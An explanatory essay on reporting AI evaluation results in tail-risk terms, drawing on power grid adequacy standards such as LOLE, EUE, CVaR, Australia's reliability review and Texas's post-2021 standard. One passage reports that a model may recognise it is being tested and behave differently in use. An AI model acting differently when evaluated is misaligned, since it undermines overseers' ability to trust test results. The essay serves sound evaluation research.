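# Reporting AI reliability in tail terms, as power grid adequacy standards do

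## Average scores, rare failures and the comparison with power grids

In an AI evaluation, a developer, a government institute or an outside group gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores what it does. The headline result is usually an average, such as the share of tasks the system completed. Average-case reporting, which summarizes a system by its mean score or mean failure rate, works well enough for comparing systems on ordinary work. It gives much less information about the tail, the rare and worst part of the distribution of outcomes. A system can fail badly in rare conditions and still have a good average score.

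Power engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A power plant's rated output is a poor guide to what the plant delivers when electricity runs short, so planners developed measures of these rare shortages and standards that limit them. Whether AI evaluators can borrow those methods depends on details of both fields, including how AI scores are produced.

### From trials to a mean

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines several useful terms. A task is one test, with fixed inputs and a stated rule for what counts as success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and evaluators run several trials per task because a model's output varies between runs. A grader scores the result, and may be code that checks whether a program passes its tests, a second AI model that applies written criteria, or a person. An agent is an AI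 model that takes actions through tools over many steps, and its own account of its work is weak evidence of success. It may report that it has booked a flight, but the trial succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

Evaluators then combine the question scores, usually by taking their grand mean, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each and passes 450 of the 500 trials. Its headline score is 90%.

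Even that figure is ambiguous. It may describe performance on these 100 tasks, or it may estimate performance on the wider population of similar tasks they were drawn from. NIST separates the two because the second needs a wider margin of error. Neither reading covers tasks unlike those in the test.

### What the mean discards

Two agents that each attempt 100 tasks five times can both score 90% but fail in different patterns. One might fail all five trials on the same ten tasks and pass everything else, while the other fails a single trial on each of fifty tasks. The first agent's owner can keep it away from those ten tasks until someone fixes them, but the second agent's owner can't tell which task will fail next, because the failures are spread across half the tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers there sent to NIST about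 its draft evaluation guidance, bases part of its case on the fact that accuracy figures can't distinguish these two agents, though only the first allows a targeted repair.

The two agents would score differently on pass^k, a stricter measure that Anthropic describes as the probability that all k trials of a task succeed. In the imaginary case, 90% of the first agent's tasks pass all five trials, but only 50% of the second agent's do. The measure falls quickly as k grows. An agent that succeeds on 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time.

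Real benchmarks show the same pattern in a milder form. NIST looked at two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83% each. One set contained word problems about simple tables, and the other contained logical statements to judge valid or invalid. The models' results on any single table question were fairly consistent, but some table questions were much harder for them than others. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question. The two averages alone would not show this difference.

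An average score also hides how severe the failures are. Suppose an agent fails fifty tasks, returning a result in the wrong format on forty-nine and deleting a company's production database on the other. A pass-or-fail grader counts all fifty the same, and the mean is still 90%. The Princeton University researchers want evaluators to publish worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity beside the average, because a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent harmless ones.

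Evaluators have all of this information and lose it when they summarise, but some bad outcomes never appear in the test at all. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies behaviours that are so rare under ordinary prompts that average-case evaluation misses them, but that are harmful when triggered. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that people query these models billions of times a day, so even rare behaviours will occur. If a model misbehaves on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, while a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce about a thousand such failures daily.

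A better summary statistic can't fix that, because the test data contain no rare failures to summarise. Evaluators would have to collect more data or search for failures more efficiently, and either costs money. For workflows built on language models, where each run takes several model calls, *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) identifies the evaluation budget as a frequent limit on measuring rare severe failures.

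Official guidance has begun to reflect this point. In its best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. That is sensible, but the recommendation takes up half a sentence, and the document does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator following it would still have to decide which worst cases to count and how bad is too bad, two questions that grid planners have had to settle.

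### A solar farm on a winter evening

A generator's nameplate capacity is the maximum output it can produce without exceeding its design limits, and its manufacturer sets the figure, according to *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). A solar farm with a nameplate capacity of 100 megawatts might average 20 megawatts over a year, which engineers express as a capacity factor of 20%. Neither the maximum nor the average helps a grid operator at six o'clock on a January evening, when people come home, turn up the heating and cook, because the sun has set and the farm produces nothing.

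A model's mean score resembles a generator's capacity factor, since it averages over whatever conditions the test included. Some evaluations come closer to nameplate capacity. When evaluators want to know the most a model can do, they adjust prompts and settings to draw out its best performance, a practice that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science endorses for that purpose. The result is a legitimate measurement of a maximum, and it is misleading only if a buyer takes it as a guarantee of performance under poor conditions.

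The operator needs firm capacity, the output that the system can count on when supply is short. This can be far below nameplate capacity. Power Magazine reports figures for new plants from the *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's bulk power system. Solar additions had a nameplate capacity of 11,097 megawatts, and NERC counted 1,176 megawatts of this, or about 11%, towards the winter peak. For new batteries, the share was about 57%.

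Firm capacity is an estimate, though, and planners revise it. In the same assessment, the nameplate capacity of wind power fell by only 562 megawatts, while its counted contribution at peak fell by 14,238. NERC attributed the second drop to new valuations, in some areas, of what wind can deliver in peak hours. The estimate also depends on the rest of the system. IEA Wind (2025), an international research programme, gives the example of a region where demand peaks in summer. The first solar farm there helps a good deal. As more farms cover the afternoon, the hours of greatest need move into the evening, until a further solar farm adds nothing at the new peak, even though the panels work as well as before. Planners have a formal method for such calculations, effective load carrying capability (ELCC), which measures how much extra constant demand a system can serve, at unchanged risk, once it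 has the new plant.

Customers care more about whether they have power than about any one plant. Planners use the term "resource adequacy" for whether a power system has enough supply to meet demand across the conditions it may face. *Resource Adequacy Basics*, from the US national energy laboratory NREL, mentions hot summer afternoons and cold winter nights as the conditions to plan for. Planners simulate the system many times, with different combinations of plant outages and weather, and see how often it runs short. The risk never reaches zero. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Resource Adequacy Background*, planners call a system adequate when its measured risk is below a threshold chosen beforehand. It also says that adequacy is necessary but not sufficient for reliability, because a grid with ample supply can still fail if its voltage or frequency becomes unstable.

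### Metric, risk measure and standard

Calling a grid "adequate" therefore depends on several decisions, and people who argue about reliability figures often have different decisions in mind. *A Gradient-Based Capacity Accreditation Framework in Resource Adequacy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates three of these decisions.

The metric fixes what planners count within one period, such as one simulated year. They may count the hours of shortage, the days with any shortage, or the energy that customers wanted and did not get. To find the unserved energy they compare demand L with available supply x in every hour and add up the gaps:

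unserved energy = Σ max(L − x, 0)

An hour with supply to spare adds zero to a grid's measure of shortage, so a surplus in May cannot cancel a shortage in January. In a mean test score, however, every easy success raises the average and helps offset a disaster.

The risk measure combines the results of many simulated years into one number. It can be the mean or a tail measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome in the worst x% of cases, for a stated x. The standard is the level that this number must meet.

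An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Planners simulate two power systems for 100 years each. System A runs short every year, by 10 megawatt-hours over one hour. System B runs short in only one of the 100 years, by 1,000 megawatt-hours over five hours.

| Metric and risk measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of shortage, mean per year | 1 | 0.05 |
| Unserved energy, mean per year | 10 MWh | 10 MWh |
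| Unserved energy, mean of the worst 1% of years | 10 MWh | 1,000 MWh |

The figures are all correct, but B is twenty times better than A by the first row, equal by the second, and a hundred times worse by the third. Only B would meet a standard of at most 0.1 hours a year, and only A would meet a ceiling of 100 megawatt-hours on the worst 1% of years.

The example also shows that grid planners, like AI evaluators, use averages. Two of the planners' most common figures, loss-of-load expectation (LOLE, the expected number of days, hours or events per year in which supply falls short) and expected unserved energy (EUE), are means. These figures concern rare events because the metric ignores every hour without a shortage. But the risk measure, a mean, averages good years with terrible ones, so it can hide a system like System B. An evaluator who wants to report the tail can therefore change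 the metric, the risk measure, or both.

The same terms fit AI evaluations fairly well. In the 90% example, the metric is a pass or fail on each trial, the risk measure is the mean, and there is no standard until somebody states what score the agent needs before it may do a given job. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in language models' answers, applies several risk measures to the same metric. It gives every prompt a harm score, then summarises the scores by their mean, their spread and their CVaR, which is the average over the worst 5% of prompts. *SHARP* compares models mainly by CVaR, and a comparison can show that one model is safer than another without showing whether either is safe enough.

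The reporting period is harder to carry over from power grids to AI. Grid planners use a year, but an AI evaluator could count failures per query, per task, per user or per day of service, and a failure rate that looks tiny per query may look alarming per day. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define AI reliability as dependable performance over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. By that definition, a benchmark accuracy reported without a period or operating conditions does not measure reliability.

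### What kind of comparison this is

AI and the power grid are most often discussed together because data centres use a great deal of electricity. Skinner, in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*, reported in November 2026 that NERC expected demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed, with data centres among the causes. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) discusses resource adequacy in the literal sense of having enough power to serve such loads. The comparison of reliability methods is a separate subject, and its merits do not depend on how much electricity AI uses.

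The comparison with power grids is an analogy and may fail. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, instead bases its measures of AI agents on practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, where engineers have long treated reliability as distinct from average performance. *Assured autonomy* (2025), on the use of operations research to make AI systems dependable, does draw on the grid, and argues that the power sector already follows the right rule, "plan for adverse regimes, not typical days". However, its evidence comes from standards that require a grid to withstand defined classes of adverse events. Resource adequacy standards assign probabilities to bad conditions and accept a small amount of failure, which makes them more informative but means they need more data.

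At first, the analogy looks weakest on data. An adequacy study begins from known uncertainties, above all how often generators and power lines break down. AI evaluators would need comparable rates for models, but a model, unlike a generator, may recognise a test and behave differently in use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's behaviour can shift when something in the input suggests it is being evaluated, and that researchers cannot yet measure this awareness when the model does not state it.

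## The one-day-in-ten-years rule and measures of the tail

Across most of North America, power grid planners allow supply to fall short of demand on no more than one day in ten years, on average. The metric is the number of days with a shortage, the risk measure is the mean, and the standard is 0.1 days a year. Engineers have used this rule for more than sixty years, so they know its faults well, and an AI evaluator could easily repeat most of them.

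### Where the rule came from

*New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (Stenclik, 2024), a report for the non-profit Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), found little documentation of how or why planners chose the one-day-in-ten-years figure. Calabrese, an engineer at the New York utility Consolidated Edison and one of the first to work on the problem, wrote in 1950 that a reserve was satisfactory if it held shortages to one day in about 50 years, with operators lowering the voltage to reduce demand. Without the voltage reduction, the same reserve meant a shortage on one day in 5.6 years. Calabrese also wanted utilities to set the actual value based on local conditions and past experience.

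Most of them still settled on the same value. *Education* (Rocha Garrido, 2022), a presentation for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, dates the wide acceptance of one day in ten years to about 1960 and names C.W. Watchorn as one of its main proponents. The justification was mainly numerical, probably because computing power was limited at the time. PJM's stakeholders approved the rule in the early 1970s. *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger, 2011) describes it as the primary, if not the only, basis on which utilities set their reserve margins, the spare capacity they keep above expected peak demand. It attributes the rule's survival partly to customers, who rarely complain about the reliability it gives them. That is weak support, since customers would complain just as rarely if planners had overbuilt the grid and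 spread the cost thinly over every bill.

The rule is widely used, but it is not a national requirement. One NERC standard requires planners to calculate the reserve margin that would meet the rule, but not to build enough capacity to reach that margin.

The wording also misleads people. A "day" is any day with a shortage, whether of fifteen minutes or 24 hours, and the "ten years" are simulated years, so the rule doesn't guarantee anything about a particular decade. *Resource Adequacy*, from the electricity industry's research institute EPRI, warns against converting the rule into 24 hours in ten years or one event in ten years. European countries count hours instead, and Belgium, France and Great Britain each allow three a year. If a typical shortage lasts one to three hours, the North American rule equals 0.1 to 0.3 hours a year, which is at least ten times stricter. The gap would shrink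 if shortages lasted longer.

### How planners check a grid against it

Planners use simulations to test whether a grid meets the standard, because watching the real grid would take too long. If shortage days arrive at random, a grid exactly at the standard has a 37% chance of going a decade without one, and a grid with twice the permitted risk still has a 14% chance.

Each run begins with a past year of weather, which shapes hourly demand and the output of wind and solar farms. The model then draws random breakdowns for the other plants, at the rate their records suggest. For each of the year's 8,760 hours, it adds up the remaining supply and compares it with demand. Planners repeat this with other weather years and other breakdowns. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), for example, uses 13 weather years, about 100 random breakdown patterns and three levels of peak demand, according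 to the *Review of the form of the reliability standard and administered price cap* (2024) by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the rules for the country's main electricity market. Every combination of these would make about 3,900 simulated years.

The measures all come from the same simulated hours. Let s be the shortage in one hour, max(L − x, 0), with L for demand and x for supply as before. For N equally likely simulated years, with each sum running over the years:

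LOLE = (1/N) × Σ (days in the year on which s > 0 in any hour)

loss-of-load hours (LOLH) = (1/N) × Σ (hours in the year in which s > 0)

EUE = (1/N) × Σ U, where U is the total of s over all hours of the year

CVaR = (1/qN) × Σ U, counting only the worst share q of the years

Value at risk (VaR), a related measure, is the level that only those worst years exceed. If the worst year became twice as bad, CVaR would rise but VaR would not change.

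When LOLE comes out above 0.1, planners add capacity to the model and run it again until the grid passes, then usually state the result as a reserve margin. Some planners who invoke the one-day-in-ten-years rule test compliance differently. *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* explains the method used by WECC, the body that oversees reliability in western North America. WECC's planners compare the range of possible demand with the range of possible supply in every hour, and report a shortfall in any hour when the probability of running short exceeds 0.02%. If a grid were exactly at this limit all year, its expected shortage would be about 1.75 hours.

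### Ten plants and a cold day

All of these measures depend on how the model draws its breakdowns, as a small invented grid shows. It has ten plants of 100 megawatts each, and demand is 600 megawatts every day. Each plant is out of action on 10% of days. The grid can lose four plants and still meet demand, but it falls short if it loses five. When plants fail independently, the chance of five or more failures on the same day is

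P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k) ≈ 0.0016, for k from 5 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k plants out of ten. Over 365 days this gives about 0.60 days of shortage a year.

Now suppose one day in 100 is so cold that each plant has a 50% chance of being out, and the outage rate on ordinary days is about 9.6%, so each plant's average is still 10%. The grid then falls short on about 2.8 days a year. There are fewer than four cold days in a year, but they account for 2.3 of the days with shortages, because a shortage is more likely than not on a cold day.

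| | Independent outages | With cold days |
|---|---|---|
| Average outage rate of each plant | 10% | 10% |
| Days with a shortage, per year | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| Average size of a shortage | 110 MW | 183 MW |
| Eight or more plants out at once | once in 7,300 years | once in 5 years |
| Plants needed to meet the one-in-ten rule | 12 | 20 |

The bottom row shows how many more plants the grid would need to meet the rule. It would need two if outages were independent but ten with cold days, because the new plants fail in the cold along with the old ones.

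Engineers call it correlated failure when many units fail together because they share a cause. Mancarella (2022), in *Considerations in support of the 2022 Reliability Standards and Settings Review*, a briefing note for the AEMC, lists independent outages among the assumptions that adequacy studies have traditionally made, more or less openly. This simplification was tolerable on a grid of conventional plants, where an average shortage gave a fair picture of most shortages. It is harder to defend now that weather drives supply as well as demand.

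Copies of one AI model may have more in common than ten power plants do. A confusing input or a faulty update could make every copy fail at once, and an evaluator who measures the failure rate one task at a time would not detect this risk.

LOLE rose almost fivefold once the model included cold days, so an average of rare events can reflect correlated failure. A planner who wrongly assumed that failures were independent would underestimate CVaR as well as LOLE.

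### What the averages leave out

Even with a correct model, LOLE counts a small shortage and a vast one alike. Two American blackouts six months apart show how much this matters. Stenclik's report gives these figures for the California heat wave of August 2020 and the Texas winter storm of February 2021:

| | California 2020 | Texas 2021 | Texas relative to California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate events | 2 | 1 | half |
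| Days | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| Hours | 6 | 71 | 12 times |
| Unserved energy | 2,700 MWh | 990,000 MWh | 367 times |

California had more separate events than Texas, and Texas was only twice as bad when measured in days, the metric the one-in-ten rule uses. Suppose a grid had a disaster as large as Texas's every 50 years and no other shortages. Its LOLE would be 4 ÷ 50, or 0.08 days a year, so it would pass the rule. Stenclik considers the same case and finds the result obviously unacceptable given the deaths and economic damage.

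EUE distinguishes the two grids much better. The grid with the Texan disaster would have an EUE of 19,800 megawatt-hours a year. A grid with a Californian heat wave every 20 years would exactly meet the one-in-ten limit and have an EUE of only 135 megawatt-hours a year.

The choice of metric can also change what planners buy. In a preliminary PJM simulation, 67% of the shortage days came in summer, the shortage hours were split evenly between summer and winter, and 68% of the unserved energy came in winter. Planners would therefore put their spending toward preparing for summer heat if they looked only at days, and toward winter cold if they looked at energy.

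For a long time this mattered less, because most shortages were of similar size and LOLE also served as a rough guide to unserved energy. Batteries weaken that link because they can cover a shortage of a few hours, so the shortages that remain tend to be long. In *Beyond 1-day-in-10-Years*, Stenclik argues that planners could improve matters with existing tools by giving more weight to EUE.

But EUE is still a mean, so grids as different as the invented Systems A and B can have the same value. Dent and colleagues (2023), whose work the ESIG report describes, modelled the British grid with increasing amounts of wind power while holding EUE constant. As wind capacity grew, shortages occurred on fewer days but were more severe. Under a standard based on EUE alone, all of those grids would count as equally reliable.

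### The argument over adding the tail

The ESIG task force's 2024 report recommended that planners keep LOLE, add EUE and some indicator of tail risk, and justify the chosen level of reliability by its cost. The task force left the numerical limits to regulators in each region, reasoning that society should decide how much risk to accept. In an informal poll of more than 175 specialists and other interested parties, 73% agreed that a new criterion was justified, and EUE was the most popular single metric. By then, planners in Texas and the Pacific Northwest were already drafting standards with explicit limits on the tail.

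Planners could also publish the whole distribution of simulated shortages. Stephen (2022) recommended this, along with a closer look at individual events, in the NREL presentation *Evolving Metrics for Resource Adequacy Assessment*. Readers can calculate CVaR from the distribution and can also see whether the risk lies in many brief shortages or a few long ones. But the distribution does not provide a pass or a fail, and somebody still has to turn it into an amount of capacity to buy. CVaR gives planners one number to set a limit on, but it hides the shape of the tail.

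The most serious objection to any tail measure is the shortage of data. A grid exactly at the one-in-ten limit would produce about 390 shortage days in 3,900 simulated years, but if those years reuse 13 years of weather, the worst results may all trace back to one or two bad winters. A study of a future Texan grid with more renewable power drew on 40 years of weather, and nearly half of the simulated shortages fell on just three days of that record. The tail estimate depends on whether such days return every 40 years or every 200, and more computing cannot settle that. AI evaluators can run more trials, whereas grid planners cannot add more winters to the weather record, but extra trials only help if the test includes the conditions that cause the failures.

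Tail measures are sensitive to modelling choices too. In the same study of the future Texan grid, researchers also ran a comparison in which they changed only the way operators used batteries during a shortage:

| | Use batteries at once | Shorten the shortage | Make the shortage shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLE, days per year | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| LOLH, hours per year | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
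| Deepest shortage | 9.0 GW | 6.3 GW | 4.3 GW |
| EUE, MWh per year | 725 | 725 | 725 |

The deepest shortage falls by more than half from the first column to the last, so picking a convenient assumption would make a limit on depth easier to meet. The old rule has the same problem, since one grid passes it at 0.08 days and fails at 0.11 with no change to its power plants. Only the total unserved energy holds steady, because the batteries deliver the same amount of energy however operators spread it. A CVaR of unserved energy should therefore depend less on the choice of assumption than a limit on the longest or deepest shortage.

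Stenclik suggests stress testing for events whose probability nobody can credibly estimate. Planners take a specific hard case, such as a severe cold spell with little gas available, and check how the grid would cope. This avoids false precision about once-in-a-century storms, and it may point to remedies other than building more plants in the same freezing region, such as power lines to a warmer one. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the cases, and the test is worthless if they are too mild and leads to expensive overbuilding if they are implausibly severe.

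### Australia's debate over CVaR

Australia has debated these questions more fully than most countries, and it started with a better standard than the North American rule. In its main electricity market, expected unserved energy in each region may not exceed 0.002% of the year's demand. This standard accounts for the size of shortfalls, but it is an average.

In 2022 the Reliability Panel, a group of industry and consumer representatives within the AEMC, floated a standard that would combine the average with the tail:

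w × EUE + (1 − w) × CVaR

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. AEMO (2022) welcomed the move, because it wanted the standard to reflect both the size and the probability of shortages. In August of that year Mancarella, of the University of Melbourne, made the academic case for a combination of this kind. The weight on the tail would work like an insurance premium, and planners could set it by asking how much consumers would pay for protection against extreme events.

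Much of the later dispute was about whether consumers want that insurance. A tail measure makes most sense if harm grows faster than the shortage does, and Stenclik argues that longer and larger blackouts do disproportionate damage. The Australian Energy Council (2023), which represents electricity companies, concluded the opposite from data on what customers would pay to avoid interruptions. To a household, a three-hour interruption is less than three times as inconvenient as a one-hour one. *Advice on the form of the reliability standard* (2023), which Endgame Economics wrote for the Council, adds that operators rotate the cuts between groups of customers. A huge regional shortage may therefore reach each household as one brief cut, so supporters of a tail measure would have to show that individual households are averse to their own share of the risk.

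These positions can be reconciled. The Australian customer survey covers interruptions of one, three, six and twelve hours, and rotating outages among customers spreads the burden well when the shortage is modest. In Texas, operators at times had to cut more than 30% of demand, and the shortage lasted 71 hours. Neither the survey nor the argument about rotation is much help in estimating the harm from a blackout on that scale. The dispute was therefore about whether such events were a realistic prospect in Australia.

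To find out, the Panel built a model of a future grid with a high share of wind and solar power, removed capacity until shortages appeared, and ran it on 94 years of weather instead of AEMO's usual 13. As renewable power grew, shortages became rarer, longer and deeper, and moved from summer to winter. The longest lasted 14 hours, or 21 in a version with all the capacity restored. In fewer than 2% of shortages, customers had more than one round of power cuts. The few events too rare to affect the average had a likelihood approaching once in 100 years or less.

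In June 2024 the Panel kept the average, with the support of 11 of the 12 organisations that responded to its draft. It argued against CVaR in particular because the public would find the result hard to understand, and because somebody would have to decide how much of the distribution counts as the tail and how heavily to weight it, which would require new data on consumer preferences. CVaR was also less stable. The model had produced no events of the feared kind, so the Panel added artificial ones to test each candidate measure. It found that the more sensitive it made CVaR to large events, the more CVaR could fluctuate when there were none. The Panel also objected that any attempt to cover the extreme tail would be expensive, because consumers would have to pay for a plant built for a once-in-a-century shortage even though it might never run.

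Only AEMO dissented, and by then it wanted separate limits on the frequency, depth and duration of shortages instead of CVaR, as people could picture these more easily. The Panel replied that AEMO could describe the existing standard in those terms, and was already publishing charts of the depth and duration of simulated shortages. Separate limits would also rule out trade-offs that consumers might welcome, such as having far fewer shortages that each last slightly longer.

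The decision was reasonable on this evidence, but there is less evidence about the tail than there seems to be. The Panel called 94 data points relatively few for inferring probabilities, and resampled its results to create 100,000 synthetic years. Resampling can recombine bad spells in new ways, but it cannot add a kind of weather that was absent from the 94 years. The metric is also incomplete, because Australia's definition of unserved energy excludes security incidents that arise from several simultaneous contingencies, or from "acts of God" at existing power stations. A storm that disabled many plants together, like the cold day in the ten-plant grid, might therefore not count, and then no risk measure based on the metric would reflect it.

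The cost argument is relevant to whether a tail limit should be binding, but publishing the CVaR beside the average would not require anyone to build anything. Mancarella had also agreed with the Panel that markets alone might not pay for protection against extreme events, and had suggested tools such as strategic reserves.

Australia has since moved towards accepting more shortages. In April 2026, AEMC's *2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* (2026) recommended raising the limit from 0.002% to 0.003% for the four years from July 2028, which still requires a rule change. New gas plants had become more expensive, and people surveyed valued reliability less than before. The Panel described the change in two ways. As an average, unserved energy would rise from 10 to 16 minutes a year. As a rare event, it would be like half the population having five hours of rotating cuts once a decade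 instead of three. Both descriptions have the same average, but only the second shows a household what a shortage would be like.

*Measures of Reliability Risk for the Australian Energy Sector* (Boland, Fresacher and colleagues, 2026) is the newest technical contribution. It develops ideas from a 2023 workshop that the Panel had considered in its review, and two of its nine authors work at the AEMC. In the paper, every measure combines three choices. The first is how to treat a surplus or shortage at a given moment, for instance whether spare supply can be stored in batteries to offset a later shortage. The second is how to summarise a whole period, by total energy, duration, worst moment or number of outages. The third is how to summarise many simulated periods, by their mean, their CVaR or the probability of passing some threshold. The options listed give 80 combinations, one of which is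 Australia's current standard.

Boland and colleagues then tried several measures on AEMO's simulations for New South Wales from mid-2025 to mid-2028. The simulated values of unserved energy had a mean of 706 megawatt-hours and a median of 504. They consider the median the better guide to a typical value, which may be so, but the Panel had tested a median-based standard and found it worse than the average at detecting large events. At the 99% level, VaR was 2,731 megawatt-hours and CVaR, the average of the results beyond VaR, was 3,079. The difference is only about 13%, which fits the Panel's finding that the simulations contain no extremely large events. But the data set has only 68 simulated runs based on 11 years of weather, so it is poor evidence about anything rarer.

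Boland and colleagues recommend combining measures that have low correlations with each other. Some pairs of measures in their study had correlations above 0.8, so reporting both measures in such a pair adds little. AI evaluators could apply the same check to their own long lists of scores. The paper also treats the choice of a standard as a problem of minimising total cost, but it does not estimate what Australian consumers would pay for a given reduction in the tail.

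## Texas: the 2021 blackout and the three-part reliability standard

Texas set its reliability standard after a real disaster, whereas Australia's Reliability Panel had to add artificial ones to its model because its simulations produced none. In February 2021 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, cut off customers for 71 hours during a winter storm. The state's utility regulator responded with limits on how often shortages may happen, how long they may last and how deep they may be. It adopted these limits in September 2024, three months after the Australian panel rejected a similar set.

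### How one storm disabled a thousand generators

In the week of 14 February 2021, the temperature fell to 6°F (−14°C) in Austin and 10°F (−12°C) in Houston. Demand on the ERCOT grid reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts on the evening of the 14th, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. At the same time, generators were freezing and shutting down.

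The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas markets, investigated the outages with NERC and its regional bodies. The inquiry, described in FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021), covered Texas and other parts of the south-central United States. FERC counted 4,124 outages, cuts in output or failed starts at 1,045 generating units, about four per unit. Of these units, 604 ran on gas.

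The cold froze equipment at the power plants and cut off their fuel. Producers shut in gas wells, and gas gathering and processing facilities broke down, so many gas-fired plants ran short of fuel, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Between 8 and 17 February, gas production fell by 28% across the 48 contiguous states. In Texas it fell 70.1% below its January average. Meanwhile, people needed more electricity for heating.

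The plants in the invented ten-plant grid shared only the weather. Plants that also share a fuel supply are more likely to fail together. One broken gas processing facility can stop several power plants, and an engineer who inspected those plants one at a time would find nothing wrong with their machinery. A company that runs many AI agents on one database or software service faces a similar risk.

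A planner who prepares for an extreme case can still miss such a failure. ERCOT estimates typical and extreme conditions before each winter. For winter 2024–25, its typical estimate of peak demand was 77,883 megawatts. Texas RE, which oversees reliability in the ERCOT region, reported an actual peak of 80,376 megawatts, about 10,800 below the extreme estimate. An extreme estimate is useful as long as conditions stay within it, but it does not give the probability of worse conditions. ERCOT's monthly outlooks now also include a probabilistic model.

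### Limits on frequency, duration and magnitude

In 2021 the Texas legislature ordered the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set reliability requirements for the ERCOT region. The commission then adopted 16 TAC 25.508, *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region*. ERCOT must simulate the grid many times, for the current year and for three years ahead, and the grid must meet three criteria in those simulations.

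| Criterion | What ERCOT measures | Limit | Share of simulations that may break the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Shortage events per year, on average | At most 0.1 | Not applicable, as the limit is on the average |
| Duration | Length of an event | Less than 12 hours | 1% |
| Magnitude | Demand cut off in the worst hour of an event | Less than operators can safely rotate among customers | 1% |

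The frequency criterion resembles the one-day-in-ten-years rule, but it counts events instead of days, so it is more lenient towards long blackouts. The 2021 blackout lasted several days but was one event. If it happened again every ten years and there were no other blackouts, Texas would average several times the traditional limit of 0.1 days a year, but exactly 0.1 events a year, which meets the frequency criterion. Texas therefore relies on the other two criteria to exclude such disasters.

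The magnitude criterion concerns whether power cuts can be rotated. When the shortage is too deep, too few other customer groups are left to take a turn, so the same people stay without power. The Australian argument about rotation no longer holds then.

ERCOT has proposed 13,988 megawatts as the magnitude limit for 2026, using information from the companies that run the transmission lines. In the 2021 blackout, Texans went without 990,000 megawatt-hours over 71 hours, an average of about 13,900 megawatts. The proposed limit is close to that average, and the shortfall in the worst hours was well above it.

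### Counting the simulations that fail

The 1% in the duration and magnitude criteria is an exceedance tolerance, the largest share of simulations that may break a stated limit. If ERCOT simulates 10,000 years, up to 100 may contain an event of 12 hours or more, and up to 100 may contain an hour in which operators cut off more demand than the magnitude limit allows. If these years don't overlap, as many as 200 could break one limit or the other. A grid that just meets the duration criterion would have about a 10% chance of at least one event of 12 hours or more in a decade.

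The table below compares three invented grids. None of them has more than one event in a year or breaks the magnitude limit.

| Shortages in 10,000 simulated years | Events per year | Years with an event of 12 hours or more | Total hours of shortage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 events of 1 hour | 0.12 | 0% | 1,200 | Fails on frequency |
| 150 events of 20 hours | 0.015 | 1.5% | 3,000 | Fails on duration |
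| 90 events of 71 hours | 0.009 | 0.9% | 6,390 | Passes |

The only grid that passes the standard has the most hours of shortage. An exceedance tolerance restricts how many years can break the limit but not how far they can exceed it, so a 13-hour event counts the same as a 71-hour one. In effect, Texas limits value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level but not conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the outcomes beyond that level.

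The count also needs many simulations. If the true rate of long events is exactly 1%, 10,000 independent simulations will typically contain between 90 and 110 of them. With only 1,000 simulations, the typical range is 7 to 13, so a grid at the limit could easily pass or fail by luck.

ERCOT's public explainer, *Reliability Standard* (2026), omits the tolerance and describes the duration limit as a maximum across all simulated outcomes. By that description, the grid would fail the standard if a single 12-hour event occurred in 10,000 simulated years, but the rule permits 100. An AI developer that published a limit on severe failures without its tolerance would leave readers similarly unsure how often the limit could be exceeded.

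### The argument over assumptions

Whether Texas passes depends heavily on the assumptions ERCOT puts into the model, and the rule makes those assumptions public. Before the assessment, ERCOT must file a list of its proposed assumptions, including the number of past weather years, the power plants it expects to open and close, and the share of weather-related outages that winter preparation prevents. The public then has at least 30 days to comment. After reading the comments, ERCOT files a final list, which the commission reviews.

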